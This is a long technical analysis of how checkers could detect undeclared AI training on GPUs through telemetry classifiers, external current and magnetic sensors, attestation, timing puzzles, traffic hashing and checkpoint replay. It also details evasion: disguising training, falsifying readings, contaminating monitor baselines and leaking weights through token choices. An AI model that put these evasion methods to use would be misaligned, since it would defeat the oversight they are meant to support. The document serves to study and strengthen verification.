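With 16-bit weights, each parameter occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token. The intensity of a forward pass is therefore roughly the number of tokens the GPU processes each time it reads the weights. Generating text for 52 users at once gives an intensity of about 52, well below 295. Processing a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a step called prefill, gives about 1,000. Training also processes thousands of tokens at once, so its intensity is above 295 too.

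Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL, mostly image recognition and prefill with small language models, and 101 of them (35%) fell inside the range of intensities they had measured for training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. Image classifiers entered the range when the batch was large enough, and some newer image models did so with a single image. Decode stayed limited by memory.

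The 35% figure shows that a rule based on intensity alone would fail on ordinary work. It does not estimate how much real inference resembles training, because Rahman and Tajdari chose these configurations as difficult cases. They conclude that a classifier has to use patterns over time.

### Patterns over time

These patterns are easy to see in large training runs. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) plots the power draw of eight machines training a 70-billion-parameter model. All eight lines drop at regular intervals, so the chart looks like a square wave. Vercellino and colleagues saw similar swings while fine-tuning a model of the same size on two to sixteen machines, and the swings grew with the number of machines.

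A GPU training alone doesn't have to wait for other GPUs, so its power draw varies less over each training cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that on one busy A100, the training cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

Reading NVML once per second can also make the rhythm of training harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power of a data centre with training steps lasting about a second, and built a detector that follows the rhythm as it drifts. With at least two readings per second, it found nearly all undisguised training. With one reading per second, it found only 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection to 32%, even at 20 readings per second. Rahman and Tajdari read NVML power once per second, and on most recent data-centre GPUs that reading is itself a one-second average.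 Both the sampling rate and the averaging would therefore have made steps this short hard for them to detect. Slower cycles, like the 4.4-second steps of the invented run, would still be visible.

This makes it surprising that accuracy barely falls with five-second windows. Each window holds five readings, too few to calculate autocorrelation at lags of 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Much of the classifier's success must come from something simpler than long cycles, such as how much the readings fluctuate from one second to the next or how closely power follows memory use. The paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the two stages, so it is also hard to tell how much of the success depends on absolute levels.

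A faster sensor can pick out a single event within a training step. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded the current ten million times per second, in five-second traces. They covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle GPU. Their 30 features do not depend on signal strength, for much the same reason that Rahman and Tajdari's second stage drops absolute levels. The classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

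The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have. The update involves a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic, so power briefly dips. Averaging readings over a full second would smooth out a short dip, but most of the useful signal lies below 20 kilohertz, so a sensor far slower than the one used in the study could still record it.

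### Ten training windows among 10,000

As with mining, a false-positive rate matters more when the unwanted work is rarer. Suppose a checker tests 10,000 windows, each from a different job, and ten of those jobs are undeclared training.

| | Windows | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 10 | 98.9% | about 10 |
| Permitted non-training work | 9,990 | 3.06% | about 306 |

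Only about 3% of the alerts are real, whereas 97.4% of the windows labelled as training in Rahman and Tajdari's test really were training. The classifier is equally good in both cases, and the difference comes only from the share of training in the data, which was more than half in their test.

For half of the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The classifier outputs a probability of training, so a checker can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator might prefer a low threshold and a cloud provider a high one, but they do not report how much training the classifier would miss at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their collection is also too small to confirm that rate, because it has 537 inference and non-AI runs. Even if every window of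 a job gave the same result, a checker would need about 3,000 independent permitted jobs with no false alarms.

### What more windows can and cannot repair

In practice, nobody would act on a single window, because at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs running only permitted inference would produce about 88,000 false alerts a day.

Combining windows solves this if the errors are independent. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. About four of them would be flagged for a permitted job and about 119 for a training job. A rule that raises an alarm when more than half are flagged would therefore almost never be wrong.

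But windows from the same job resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two windows in a job, then n windows carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the hour's 120 windows are worth about nine, and with ρ = 0.5 they are worth about two. In the extreme case, the 3.06% consists of jobs that the classifier gets wrong in every window. Of 9,990 permitted jobs, it would then flag 306 all day long, and more windows would only make it look more certain. Rahman and Tajdari do not report how their errors are distributed over runs.

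Kimpson's prefill recordings are a real example of the extreme case. The hardened forest labelled every window of that permitted job as training, so any rule based on counting windows would raise an alarm. Only retraining the forest on new examples or using a different method could fix the error. After their last round of tests, Rahman and Tajdari collected more recordings of ordinary language-model inference on data-centre GPUs.

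In their data-centre simulation, Kimpson and colleagues combine five-minute windows in a more careful way. For each window, they calculate p, roughly the share of training-free windows that look at least as much like training. They convert it into a factor

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the factors together as the windows arrive. A typical innocent window with p = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71 and lowers the product, while a suspicious one with p = 0.01 gives 5. The detector raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Across innocent windows, the factor averages 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance that an innocent facility ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, there were three false alarms.

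The method limits false alarms only if the facility's permitted work resembles the windows used to calculate p. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers dedicated to prefill and large batches of offline inference may have a regular cycle much like training's. If such a job typically scored p = 0.01, the product would pass 1,000 after five windows, or 25 minutes, and the job would set off a false alarm every time it ran.

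Combining windows can also discard correct alerts. In reinforcement learning, generation may take up well over half the time, so a majority rule would label the whole job as inference even if the classifier recognised every training phase. A rule that reacts to a few suspicious windows in a row would keep those alerts but let more false ones through. Kimpson's monitor for GPU supply current starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look unusual. It raised no alarms during 28 minutes of declared text generation and one during more than eight hours of idling. The 28 minutes are little evidence of a low false alarm rate, since they are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 per hour.

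### Gaps in the test

Rahman and Tajdari used one machine at a time, with at most eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs across many machines. They expect large runs to be easier to recognise because the GPUs must exchange so much data. That is plausible, but the nine readings do not cover NVLink or the network between machines, so the classifier could detect these exchanges only through their effects on readings such as power and utilisation.

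All the GPUs were NVIDIA models released since 2020. AI chips designed by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide different readings, and nobody has shown that the features also work on them.

The recordings do not include a service that answers many users at once, which is the most serious gap for a data centre. Such a service is likely to be the most common declared inference job, and it mixes prefill for some users with decode for others in constantly changing proportions. A false-positive rate measured on simpler inference jobs may be far below the actual rate for this service, or above it. The recordings also leave out data processing and forecasting, which run on many of the same machines.

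The classifier is not given the declared workload either. It classifies whether a GPU appears to be training, and someone else has to decide whether that training is allowed.

| Declared | Actually running | Classifier's result | Does the declaration hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Inference | Not training | Yes |
| Inference | Training | Training | No |
| Training of model A | Training of model A | Training | Yes |
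| Training of model A | Training of model B | Training | No |
| Inference | Weather simulation | Not training | No |

The table assumes that the classifier makes no errors. Comparing its output with the declared job type would settle the first three cases, and the first-stage result would reveal the weather simulation. The swap from model A to model B would still go undetected. The 306 false alerts in the base-rate example therefore arise only on GPUs declared to be doing something other than training. On GPUs declared to be training, the classifier provides almost no additional information.

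Kimpson's monitor learns only from declared work, so an alarm means that the GPU is doing something unlike that work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. A training classifier tested alongside it correctly raised no alarm for these programs, because they were not training.

With this approach, the recordings must cover everything the operator is allowed to do. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every window of prefill. When prefill was included, it flagged one window in 170. The recordings also have to span several days. With a short reference taken from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that session.

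## What changes when the operator may mislead the checker

The owner of a hijacked GPU wants accurate readings because undetected mining can be expensive. Microsoft found that cryptojacking cost targeted organisations more than $300,000 in computing fees, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. An operator under inspection may instead want the readings to be inaccurate. The operator also owns the machines, installs the monitoring software and knows far more than the checker about what the machines are doing.

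An operator who wants to mislead the checker could disguise the work so that accurate readings resemble those of a permitted job, or leave the work unchanged and falsify the readings. Better classifiers can help detect disguised work but not falsified readings. A classifier that receives yesterday's readings from a real inference job will correctly label them as inference, even if the GPU is mining today.

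### Detection rates for disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises for training workloads, measured how often the current classifier missed them, and retrained it on the new examples. They ended up with 20 kinds of disguise. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads missed one kind completely and detected several others less than 20% of the time. Once it had trained on examples of a kind, it recognised that kind every time.

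The classifier was tested on each kind of disguise after being trained without it, to estimate how well it would handle a kind nobody had catalogued.

| Disguised training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Kinds included in the classifier's training | 100% |
| 18 unfamiliar kinds, designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% on average, 59.1% for the hardest |
| The four of these 18 that ran on several GPUs | 99.6 to 100% |
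| Two unfamiliar kinds, designed with access to the classifier | 43% and 87% |

The average gives all 18 kinds equal weight, but an operator who knows which disguise works best will use that one. Against such an operator, 59% is a better guide than 95%. The average also depends on which disguises the researchers thought of, and Rahman and Tajdari expect real evaders to find others.

The multi-GPU results matter most for large training runs, which need thousands of chips. These results are encouraging, but no test used more than eight GPUs. The four kinds also form two similar pairs, so leaving one kind out still left a similar one in the training data.

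Even a 43% detection rate might expose a long run. If 43% is the share of 30-second windows flagged, a disguised job would cause about 51 alerts an hour, compared with about four from a permitted job. As with undisguised training, counting alerts helps only if the classifier's misses are spread across all jobs, and the published averages do not show whether they are.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested disguised work on a detector that measures the current in a GPU's supply cable, using 680 recordings of four kinds of disguise on 17 language models. They held out each kind in turn and trained their classifier on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an optimizer update raised detection for the hardest kind to at least 98%. An evader can't skip this update,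 because training requires updating the model's weights.

Kimpson's monitor, which learns only from declared work, flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each of five kinds of disguise. In a day of recordings, it also detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The median delay was three seconds, and the shortest episodes lasted about five seconds. A monitor of this type should be harder to fool, because a hidden job has to resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training. But the 99.9% is not comparable with the 43%, because nobody had adapted these disguises to the monitor and they did not include the kind that did best against the two classifiers.

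### The price of a disguise

Disguising hidden work usually slows it down, which affects miners and model developers differently. A miner's income falls only in proportion to the slowdown, because each hash is worth as much as before. A training run is worth little until it is nearly finished, and if it gets a fraction f of the chip time it would have had without the disguise, it takes 1/f times as long.

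Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises reduced training throughput by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. The table applies these losses to the invented 193-day run on 1,024 GPUs.

| Speed compared with open work | Miner's daily income | Duration of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (smallest measured loss) | 72% | 268 days |
| 50% | 50% | 386 days |
| 31% (largest measured loss) | 31% | 629 days |
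| 10% | 10% | 5.3 years |

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such costs make it uneconomic to disguise workloads at the frontier. That is plausible for a company in a close race, because a model released a year late may have lost most of its value.

The argument is less convincing for a state. At $1.50 per H100 per hour, the invented run would cost about $7 million if done openly and $23 million if slowed to 31% speed. For a run sixteen times larger, close to the threshold in the executive order, the slowdown would add roughly $250 million. A government that considers the model vital to its security could afford that and use more chips to avoid the delay. A group planning to misuse the model might be willing to wait.

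A longer run does give the checker more chances. If the hidden job has an independent probability p of discovery each day, it escapes for D days with probability

(1 − p)ᴰ

If the daily chance of detection, p, is 1%, the 193-day run goes undetected 14% of the time and the 629-day run only 0.2%. The disguise is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the daily risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the run, about 3.3 here. The slowed miner faced the same trade-off between speed and time undetected. But if the classifier has a blind spot that covers the whole job, p is close to zero every day and the longer run doesn't help the checker.

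### Secret and open classifiers

In their last round, Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the previous round's classifier, and the best attempts escaped it up to 94% of the time. The 43% and 87% in the table are the rates after they retrained the classifier on other disguises. They call this round "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. On this view, 95.2% is the figure to expect in practice.

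Under a treaty, though, an evader would not have to steal the classifier, because both sides would probably demand its full design as a condition of the agreement. A state is unlikely to accept a rival's classifier without inspecting it, since a secret one could leak commercial information or wrongly flag an innocent operator. With the design disclosed, the rates for an informed evader would normally apply.

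This second view is more convincing for treaties. Rahman and Tajdari's decision to release their classifier and invite others to defeat it also supports this view. A cloud provider, however, can keep its classifier private and change it without telling its tenants, so the higher average may be a fair estimate for cloud providers.

An operator with a copy of the classifier can test as many disguises as it likes in private and use only one that passes. Retraining the classifier doesn't remove this advantage if the operator also gets the new version. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether more rounds of retraining would make the classifier generally resistant to evasion, or whether an evader with access to it would always find a way to evade it.

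Under an agreement, the checker could still publish the classifier but keep secret which chips it will measure and when, choosing both at random, much as cryptographers publish their algorithms and protect only the keys. The operator would then have to maintain the disguise on every chip all the time. Random selection would not help against a disguise that always works, so a system with a published classifier also needs evidence that is hard to fake even for an operator who knows the test.

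### Three protections for the readings

All these detection rates depend on accurate readings. A power reading passes through the GPU's firmware, the driver, NVML, a monitoring program and a network before it reaches the checker. An operator with administrator rights controls most of this route and could invent readings or resend old ones from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no classifier, however good, can detect this. Falsifying readings also takes no chip time, unlike disguising a workload.

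Rahman acknowledges in a funding request on Manifund, a website for research grants, that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software libraries, and in any operating system that runs alongside the AI job, could let an evader insert false readings. Rahman and Tajdari had already stated that their results depend on accurate telemetry and listed three protections it would need.

The first is a protected path for reading the counters. The monitoring program must read the values from a source the operator cannot alter, such as an isolated part of the GPU's firmware. Without this, the other protections would preserve numbers that were already false.

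The readings then have to travel in signed and fresh messages. The GPU holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. The checker sends a random number n, and the GPU returns its readings x together with a signature

s = Sign(x, n, chip identity)

The checker verifies the signature s with the matching public key. If anyone changes the readings, the signature no longer matches. If anyone resends an old message, it contains the wrong random number n. This number is called a nonce, as is the number a miner varies, but here it shows that the message is new. A running count in each message would show the checker whether any were missing, so the operator could not leave out unfavorable readings unnoticed.

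The last protection is verified monitoring software. If the classifier runs on the operator's machine, the checker needs proof that it is the agreed version and not a copy that labels everything as inference. The checker can avoid this problem by receiving the signed readings directly and running the classifier elsewhere, but then sees more of the operator's data.

Together, these protections establish that a particular chip reported a particular value at a particular time, but they don't make the sensor more accurate. If a power sensor samples only a quarter of the running time, as Yang and Armour found on recent GPUs, signing its readings does not supply the missing measurements.

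### What NVIDIA's services provide today

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already support attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about its identity or software. In the process described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, a program on the server uses the driver and NVML to obtain signed measurements from the GPU. A verifier compares these with the signed reference values that NVIDIA publishes for genuine hardware and software. The verifier can be a local program or NVIDIA's remote service, which returns a signed result. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes an overall pass or fail and the nonce used for the check.

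These measurements differ from telemetry. NVIDIA lists them as the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware after start-up, runtime states, the low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some proprietary data. It does not mention power, utilisation or clock speed. The broad term "runtime states" presumably does not cover them either, because the verifier compares the measurements with reference values prepared in advance, and nobody can prepare a reference value for a power draw that changes every second.

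Attestation shows that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not that its reported power draw is accurate. The driver is a particular weak point because it passes the readings to NVML. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware, including the firmware the driver loads, but attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

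Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which allows a virtual machine to load only signed GPU drivers. This helps when someone other than the suspected party controls the host. The owner of a physical server can usually change its boot settings, so a checker would also need proof of how the server started.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence comes closer to continuous monitoring. According to NVIDIA, a program on each server, whose source code anyone can inspect, streams telemetry about the GPUs, the links between them and the network to a cloud service. The service also uses attestation to check the integrity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, once a day or on demand. It accepts telemetry from Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but doesn't offer attestation for them.

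NVIDIA describes the device signing its integrity evidence, but not its telemetry. Passing the daily check therefore shows that the firmware was in order at that time, but doesn't authenticate the power readings sent during the rest of the day.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service is designed for owners who want to find faults in their own machines. NVIDIA announced it as optional, and according to the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer installs the program, enrols each machine and decides how long to keep the data (365 days by default). An operator could leave some servers out, so a checker could not treat the list of enrolled machines as a complete inventory.

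Any protection inside the chip must also withstand physical attacks by an owner who can take the chip apart. Monfared and colleagues cite several successful attacks on the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors, and note that NVIDIA's security design for the H100 does not cover advanced physical attacks. A state with its own data centres and laboratories can attempt such physical attacks, unlike an intruder who rents a cloud server.

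### A magnetic sensor outside the case

A checker can measure from outside, so that the result reaches it without passing through any chip or program the operator controls, as Kimpson and colleagues explain.

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to cryptojacking. An intruder with full control of a computer can switch off software detectors or alter the GPU's own power readings, so the team attached a magnetic sensor costing about $3 to the outside of the computer's case. The equipment samples the magnetic field created by current in the GPU's power cables 38,400 times per second, and a separate small computer with no network connection analyses the signal.

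The sensor picks up a rhythm that readings taken once per second cannot show. A GPU computes hashes in large groups of threads, and each new group causes a small peak in the current. The number of peaks per second is

f = H / (number of threads in a group)

where H is the number of hashes computed per second and each thread computes one hash. Xiao and colleagues work this out for a GTX 1080 Ti. Each of its 28 SMs has about 65,500 registers, which are small storage slots for a thread's current values. A mining thread needs about 80 of them, so an SM has room for 819 threads. Threads run in sets of 32, which reduces this to 800 per SM, or 22,400 for the whole chip. At 33 million hashes per second, the GPU starts a new group about 1,473 times per second, and the measured signal had a clear peak near 1.5 kilohertz.

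Xiao and colleagues tested a mining detector on 14 GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD. They compared mining with 80 other tasks, 36 of which kept GPU utilisation above 99%. On average, the detector recognised 98.6% of the one-second mining traces, and its false-positive rate was at most 0.69% on any GPU model. In a room with more than 30 other servers, it still detected 97.4% and raised no false alarms. When the mining program or currency was absent from its training, it recognised the mining more than 98% of the time.

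Detection rates are lower on GPU models the classifier was not trained on. A classifier trained on the GTX 1080 Ti detected an average of 83.3% of mining traces on the other 13 models, and only 49% on the worst one. All 14 were consumer cards, so the study did not test the accelerators used in large AI data centres. At the average false-positive rate of 0.31%, a detector that gives one result per second would also produce about 270 false alarms a day unless it required several positive results in a row.

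The security specialist Jay Abbott told Communications of the ACM that he wanted to see false-positive rates for work that resembles mining, such as cracking hashed passwords. The 80 tasks include five in cryptography and eleven in games and graphics, but Xiao and colleagues do not report separate rates for either group.

The team tested mining alongside another program, which most GPU studies leave out. The detector found more than 96.5% of the mining as long as the other program reduced the hash rate by less than 79%. Beyond that, detection fell below 50%. When the team slowed the miner with pauses instead, detection stayed above 81% until the miner was idle about 77% of the time.

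Xiao and colleagues consider misses above that level acceptable because mining so little would be unprofitable. But a cryptojacker pays for neither the hardware nor the electricity, so mining that little would only be less profitable. The argument doesn't apply to hidden training, because at 23% of full speed the hypothetical 193-day run would take about 2.3 years and the operator would still end up with the model.

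The magnetic signature is also specific to one type of mining. It disappeared when the team removed either the arithmetic or the memory reads from Ethash. Mining with matrix multiplication, as in Pearl, depends much less on memory and may not produce the same peak. The detector treats AI training as harmless, so a declaration check would need a different classifier for the signal, like those Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson built for supply current.

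### Who guards the probe

Xiao and colleagues designed their sensor to detect a remote intruder who cannot touch it, but an operator under inspection works in the same building and may be able to. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that a current probe would need protection against tampering, access to the hardware and probably permanent on-site inspectors. Their detection rates, like Kimpson's, apply only while the probe stays where the checker put it.

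The operator can also attack Kimpson's monitor while the checker records the declared work, because the checker has to make those recordings on the operator's own chips. If undeclared training runs at the same time, the monitor will treat it as normal. In one experiment, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. Detection of the hardest hidden job fell from 100% to zero. Alarms on declared work might have revealed the problem, but the monitor raised none.

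A checker can look for such faults by running a known training job and confirming that the monitor flags it. In this case the test would have missed the fault, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test job has to resemble the declared work about as closely as a real hidden job would. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and make sure the operator cannot train during them.

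### Comparing the chip with the wall socket

A less intrusive check is to measure the electricity going into the computer and compare it with what the GPU reports. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a desktop with an RTX 5080, using a household smart plug that took a reading every second. For 13 ordinary workloads, the best fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W

The slope is close to 1, so each extra watt in the GPU's reading corresponded to about one extra watt at the wall. The 76 watts are the power used by the rest of the computer while it is working.

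Suppose NVML reports that a GPU is idle at 22 watts while the chip draws 300. The formula would predict 97 watts at the wall, but the plug would show about 367. That gap of 270 watts would be hard to miss, because the fit's typical error is 38 watts. A reading only 30 watts too low would fall within that error. The comparison also fails if the hidden job draws the same power as the declared one, because the operator then has no need to lie about power.

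The plug also detected activity that the GPU's readings did not cover. In ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the computer used 68 to 80 watts beyond the GPU's reported power. In four of the disguised types of training, the figure was 180 to 230 watts because the CPU was under heavy load. Across all 49 workloads, including the disguised ones, the fit's typical error rose to 62 watts. Rahman and Tajdari take this as evidence that wall power can reveal some disguises that GPU telemetry misses.

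In a data centre, one meter may cover a whole rack, so a discrepancy on one GPU would be a small part of the total. Voltage converters, fans and other equipment also change the signal before it reaches the meter. Kimpson and colleagues stress that claims about what reaches an external sensor remain predictions until somebody takes readings at the device and at the external meter at the same time. The desktop experiment took both readings for a single GPU. The Manifund project is a planned larger version, with six RTX 3090 cards, a current probe, magnetic and temperature sensors, microphones and a thermal camera.

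### Puzzles for a GPU nobody trusts

A checker who can neither trust the telemetry nor install a sensor can still send the GPU tasks and measure how long it takes to answer. Monfared and colleagues designed four such probes for cases where an adversary may control both the GPU and its host computer. Two of them are the hash and matrix puzzles that took longer when a language model shared the chip.

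The time it takes to solve one of these puzzles depends on luck, so a checker can learn little from a single slow answer. Solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n answers has a relative error of about 1/√n. A checker would need about 400 answers to detect a 10% slowdown at two standard deviations.

The third probe, a verifiable delay function, is much more regular. The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N, to obtain

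y = g^(2ᵀ) mod N

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processor cores cannot shorten the chain. A short proof lets the checker confirm the answer without repeating the calculation. On a T4 GPU, calculation times varied little between runs and grew almost in proportion to T, the number of squarings. Running language models on the same GPU changed these times by an amount that depended on which arithmetic units each model used.

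The fourth probe tests memory. The checker fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then sends a fresh random number at an unpredictable moment. To answer, the GPU has to compute a hash that reads scattered parts of the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for another job, the GPU must fetch it over the slower PCIe link. The extra delay is roughly

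ΔT ≈ S/B

where S is the amount of data to fetch and B is the speed of the link. In the experiment, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the GPU, it did not fit beside the random data, and the answers became visibly slower.

Unlike the other three probes, which run continuously, the memory probe has almost no effect on power or speed, but it occupies most of the memory. In the earlier example of eight GPUs serving a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights occupy 17.5 GB on each chip. Adding 60 GB of random data would leave only 2.5 GB for users' conversations. A checker would have to use less random data to let the server work properly, and a hidden job could then use any freed memory that the declared work did not need.

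The checker also has to know which chip computed the answer. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the GPU model from tiny rounding differences, but two cards of the same model round in the same way, so an undeclared H100 could compute the answer in place of a declared one. To prevent this, the checker would have to tie each answer to a particular chip, for example with a key stored inside it. The check would then depend again on the trusted hardware that the puzzles were meant to replace.

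## What evidence can identify the job after an alert

After an alert, a checker knows that a chip's readings look wrong but not which job caused them. The checker needs to identify the job because the next step may be to accuse a company or a state of breaking a rule. The owner of a hijacked machine rarely needs to know more than that the readings look wrong.

### Stopping a miner and opening an inquiry

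The usual response to a mining alert is to end the process. The owner doesn't have to find out which currency the intruder was mining, and a mistake costs little. If a cloud provider wrongly killed the hypothetical training run on 1,024 GPUs, the engineers would have to repeat about 250 steps. At 4.4 seconds per step and $1.50 per GPU per hour, repeating them would cost about $470.

When mistakes do so little harm, a device can respond automatically. In 2021, NVIDIA began selling graphics cards that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, hoping that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Miners gradually found ways around the limit, and it had lost most of its effect by the time Ethereum stopped using proof of work. Detection was easy in this case because the cards only had to recognise one algorithm.

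An AI chip with a similar limit would have to recognise every forbidden job. Baker and colleagues instead describe a "compliance-locked" chip, which would slow itself down unless it regularly received confirmation that its work was permitted. The confirmations would be based on signed certificates of the code and data the chip had used, rather than on recognising jobs from their readings. Whoever issues the confirmations could use them to sabotage a rival, so the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

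After an alert about a declared workload, the checker needs more detailed records than power and utilisation to find out which job ran and whether the rules allowed it. Ending the process would not answer those questions, and it could erase the contents of the GPU's memory, which might include the hidden model's weights. The operator may also already have a copy of the trained model.

### Counting what each kernel did

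A GPU's performance counters can count the instructions and memory accesses each kernel executes. A language model's design determines the sizes of its matrix multiplications, so a checker can infer the model's size from these counts. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check claims about a model's size.

A cloud customer who pays for a 70-billion-parameter model might want proof that the provider isn't serving a smaller one. The published code of *Wave* searches for a model below the claimed minimum size that would still fit the counts. If it finds one, the claim fails. The tests, on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100, use claimed minimums 25% below and 25% above the true size, so a 70-billion-parameter model should pass with a claimed minimum of 52.5 billion and fail with 87.5 billion. The code also checks maximum sizes, including when an operator splits large multiplications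 into smaller ones to make a model look smaller. Those tests use layers only 1,024 values wide, compared with about 8,192 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

A job takes 13 to 54 times as long while *Wave* collects its counts with Nsight Compute, by Rahman and Tajdari's figures. A checker could reduce the overall slowdown by profiling very little of the job, and *Wave*'s tests of minimum size generate only two tokens per recording. Even at 54 times the normal duration, profiling one token in 10,000 would slow a service by about 0.5%. But the flagged job may have ended before profiling starts, and an operator who knows when profiling will start can make sure the declared model is running then.

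*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares a program's counters with recordings from a trusted run of the same program. Short markers inserted before and after each kernel let the software divide the recording into segments and compare each one with its reference. A segment matches if its correlation with the reference exceeds 0.8, and four mismatches in a row raise an alarm. Comparing segments separately prevents a delay in one kernel from spoiling the rest of the comparison.

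The team tested four kinds of attack on a V100 and an RTX 4060. When an attacker made image-recognition networks skip layers, the detector caught 95% of cases on average, with a false-positive rate of 2%. It caught every case in which another program slowed the monitored one by disrupting its memory, with a false-positive rate of 4%. Of the four attacks, this one most resembles a hidden job on a shared GPU, but it is probably much easier to detect than a job designed not to interfere with other programs. The detector performed worst on very short kernels. For one sorting program, the counters gave fewer than 20 readings per kernel, and the false-positive rate in one test was 25%.

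Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the counters and that the program's owner inserts the markers honestly. But an operator under inspection could put the markers around the expected kernels and run other work elsewhere. The profiling tool they use counts only kernels in its own program context, so it would reveal a separate program only indirectly, if at all.

Detailed counters also expose more than ordinary telemetry does. In the team's recording of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, each layer appears as a separate segment, so sharing such a recording would reveal much of the model's design. Administrators often disable access to the counters because they fear such leaks. The team proposes building the comparison into the GPU hardware, which would slow programs by 4.6% on average and require new chips.

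### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

A hidden training job may not need the external network, but the finished model has to leave the cluster if the operator wants to use it elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would compute a hash of each group of network packets entering or leaving the cluster and send only the hashes to the checker, while the operator keeps the data. A glass splitter in the fibre would give the operator a copy of everything the device sends, so the operator can verify that no other information gets out.

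The checker can later choose any hash and require the operator to deliver the matching data to a sealed facility. The operator cannot substitute other data, because the hash would not match. A match proves that this data crossed the link at the recorded time. It doesn't prove which model produced the data, so the facility still has to repeat the computation.

The main cost is storage. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, and assume that every token is sent in a message of about 200 bytes. The cluster would send 40 gigabytes per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store a year of this data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Compression and more efficient messages could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

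A hash hides data only if nobody can guess the data. A single Bitcoin-mining machine can compute about 200 trillion hashes per second. At that rate, a checker could hash every sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 in 40 seconds and read short messages by finding the matching hashes. With ten tokens, the search would take over 100 million years, even if only 1,000 tokens were plausible at each position. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over many packets.

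An operator could still smuggle out data inside a model's answers. If the checker accepts small differences when repeating a computation, the operator can encode information in the choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

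The device also cannot prevent a hidden computation, and it would be very hard to stop a result of a few numbers from getting out. Guards would have to make sure that no other cable, radio signal or storage device carries data out. The device exists only as a design, though its authors expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Repeating part of the job

A checker can test a declared training run by repeating part of it. Baker and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues (2021) and Shavit (2023) for this idea. In Shavit's proposal, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the operator later has to show inspectors which training run produced it.

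During training, the operator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the data used between them. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains it on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A match is strong evidence that the declared training turns the first checkpoint into the second.

The hypothetical run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, for a total of 7,500. Each checkpoint takes up to about a terabyte. Storing them all would cost roughly €130,000 at the disk prices Cankaya and colleagues assume, compared with about $7 million for the run itself. Repeating the 500 steps between two checkpoints would take 16 GPUs about 39 hours.

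Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calculates how many such checks a random sample needs. If a fraction p of the records is false and every check of a false record reveals it, then n checks find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

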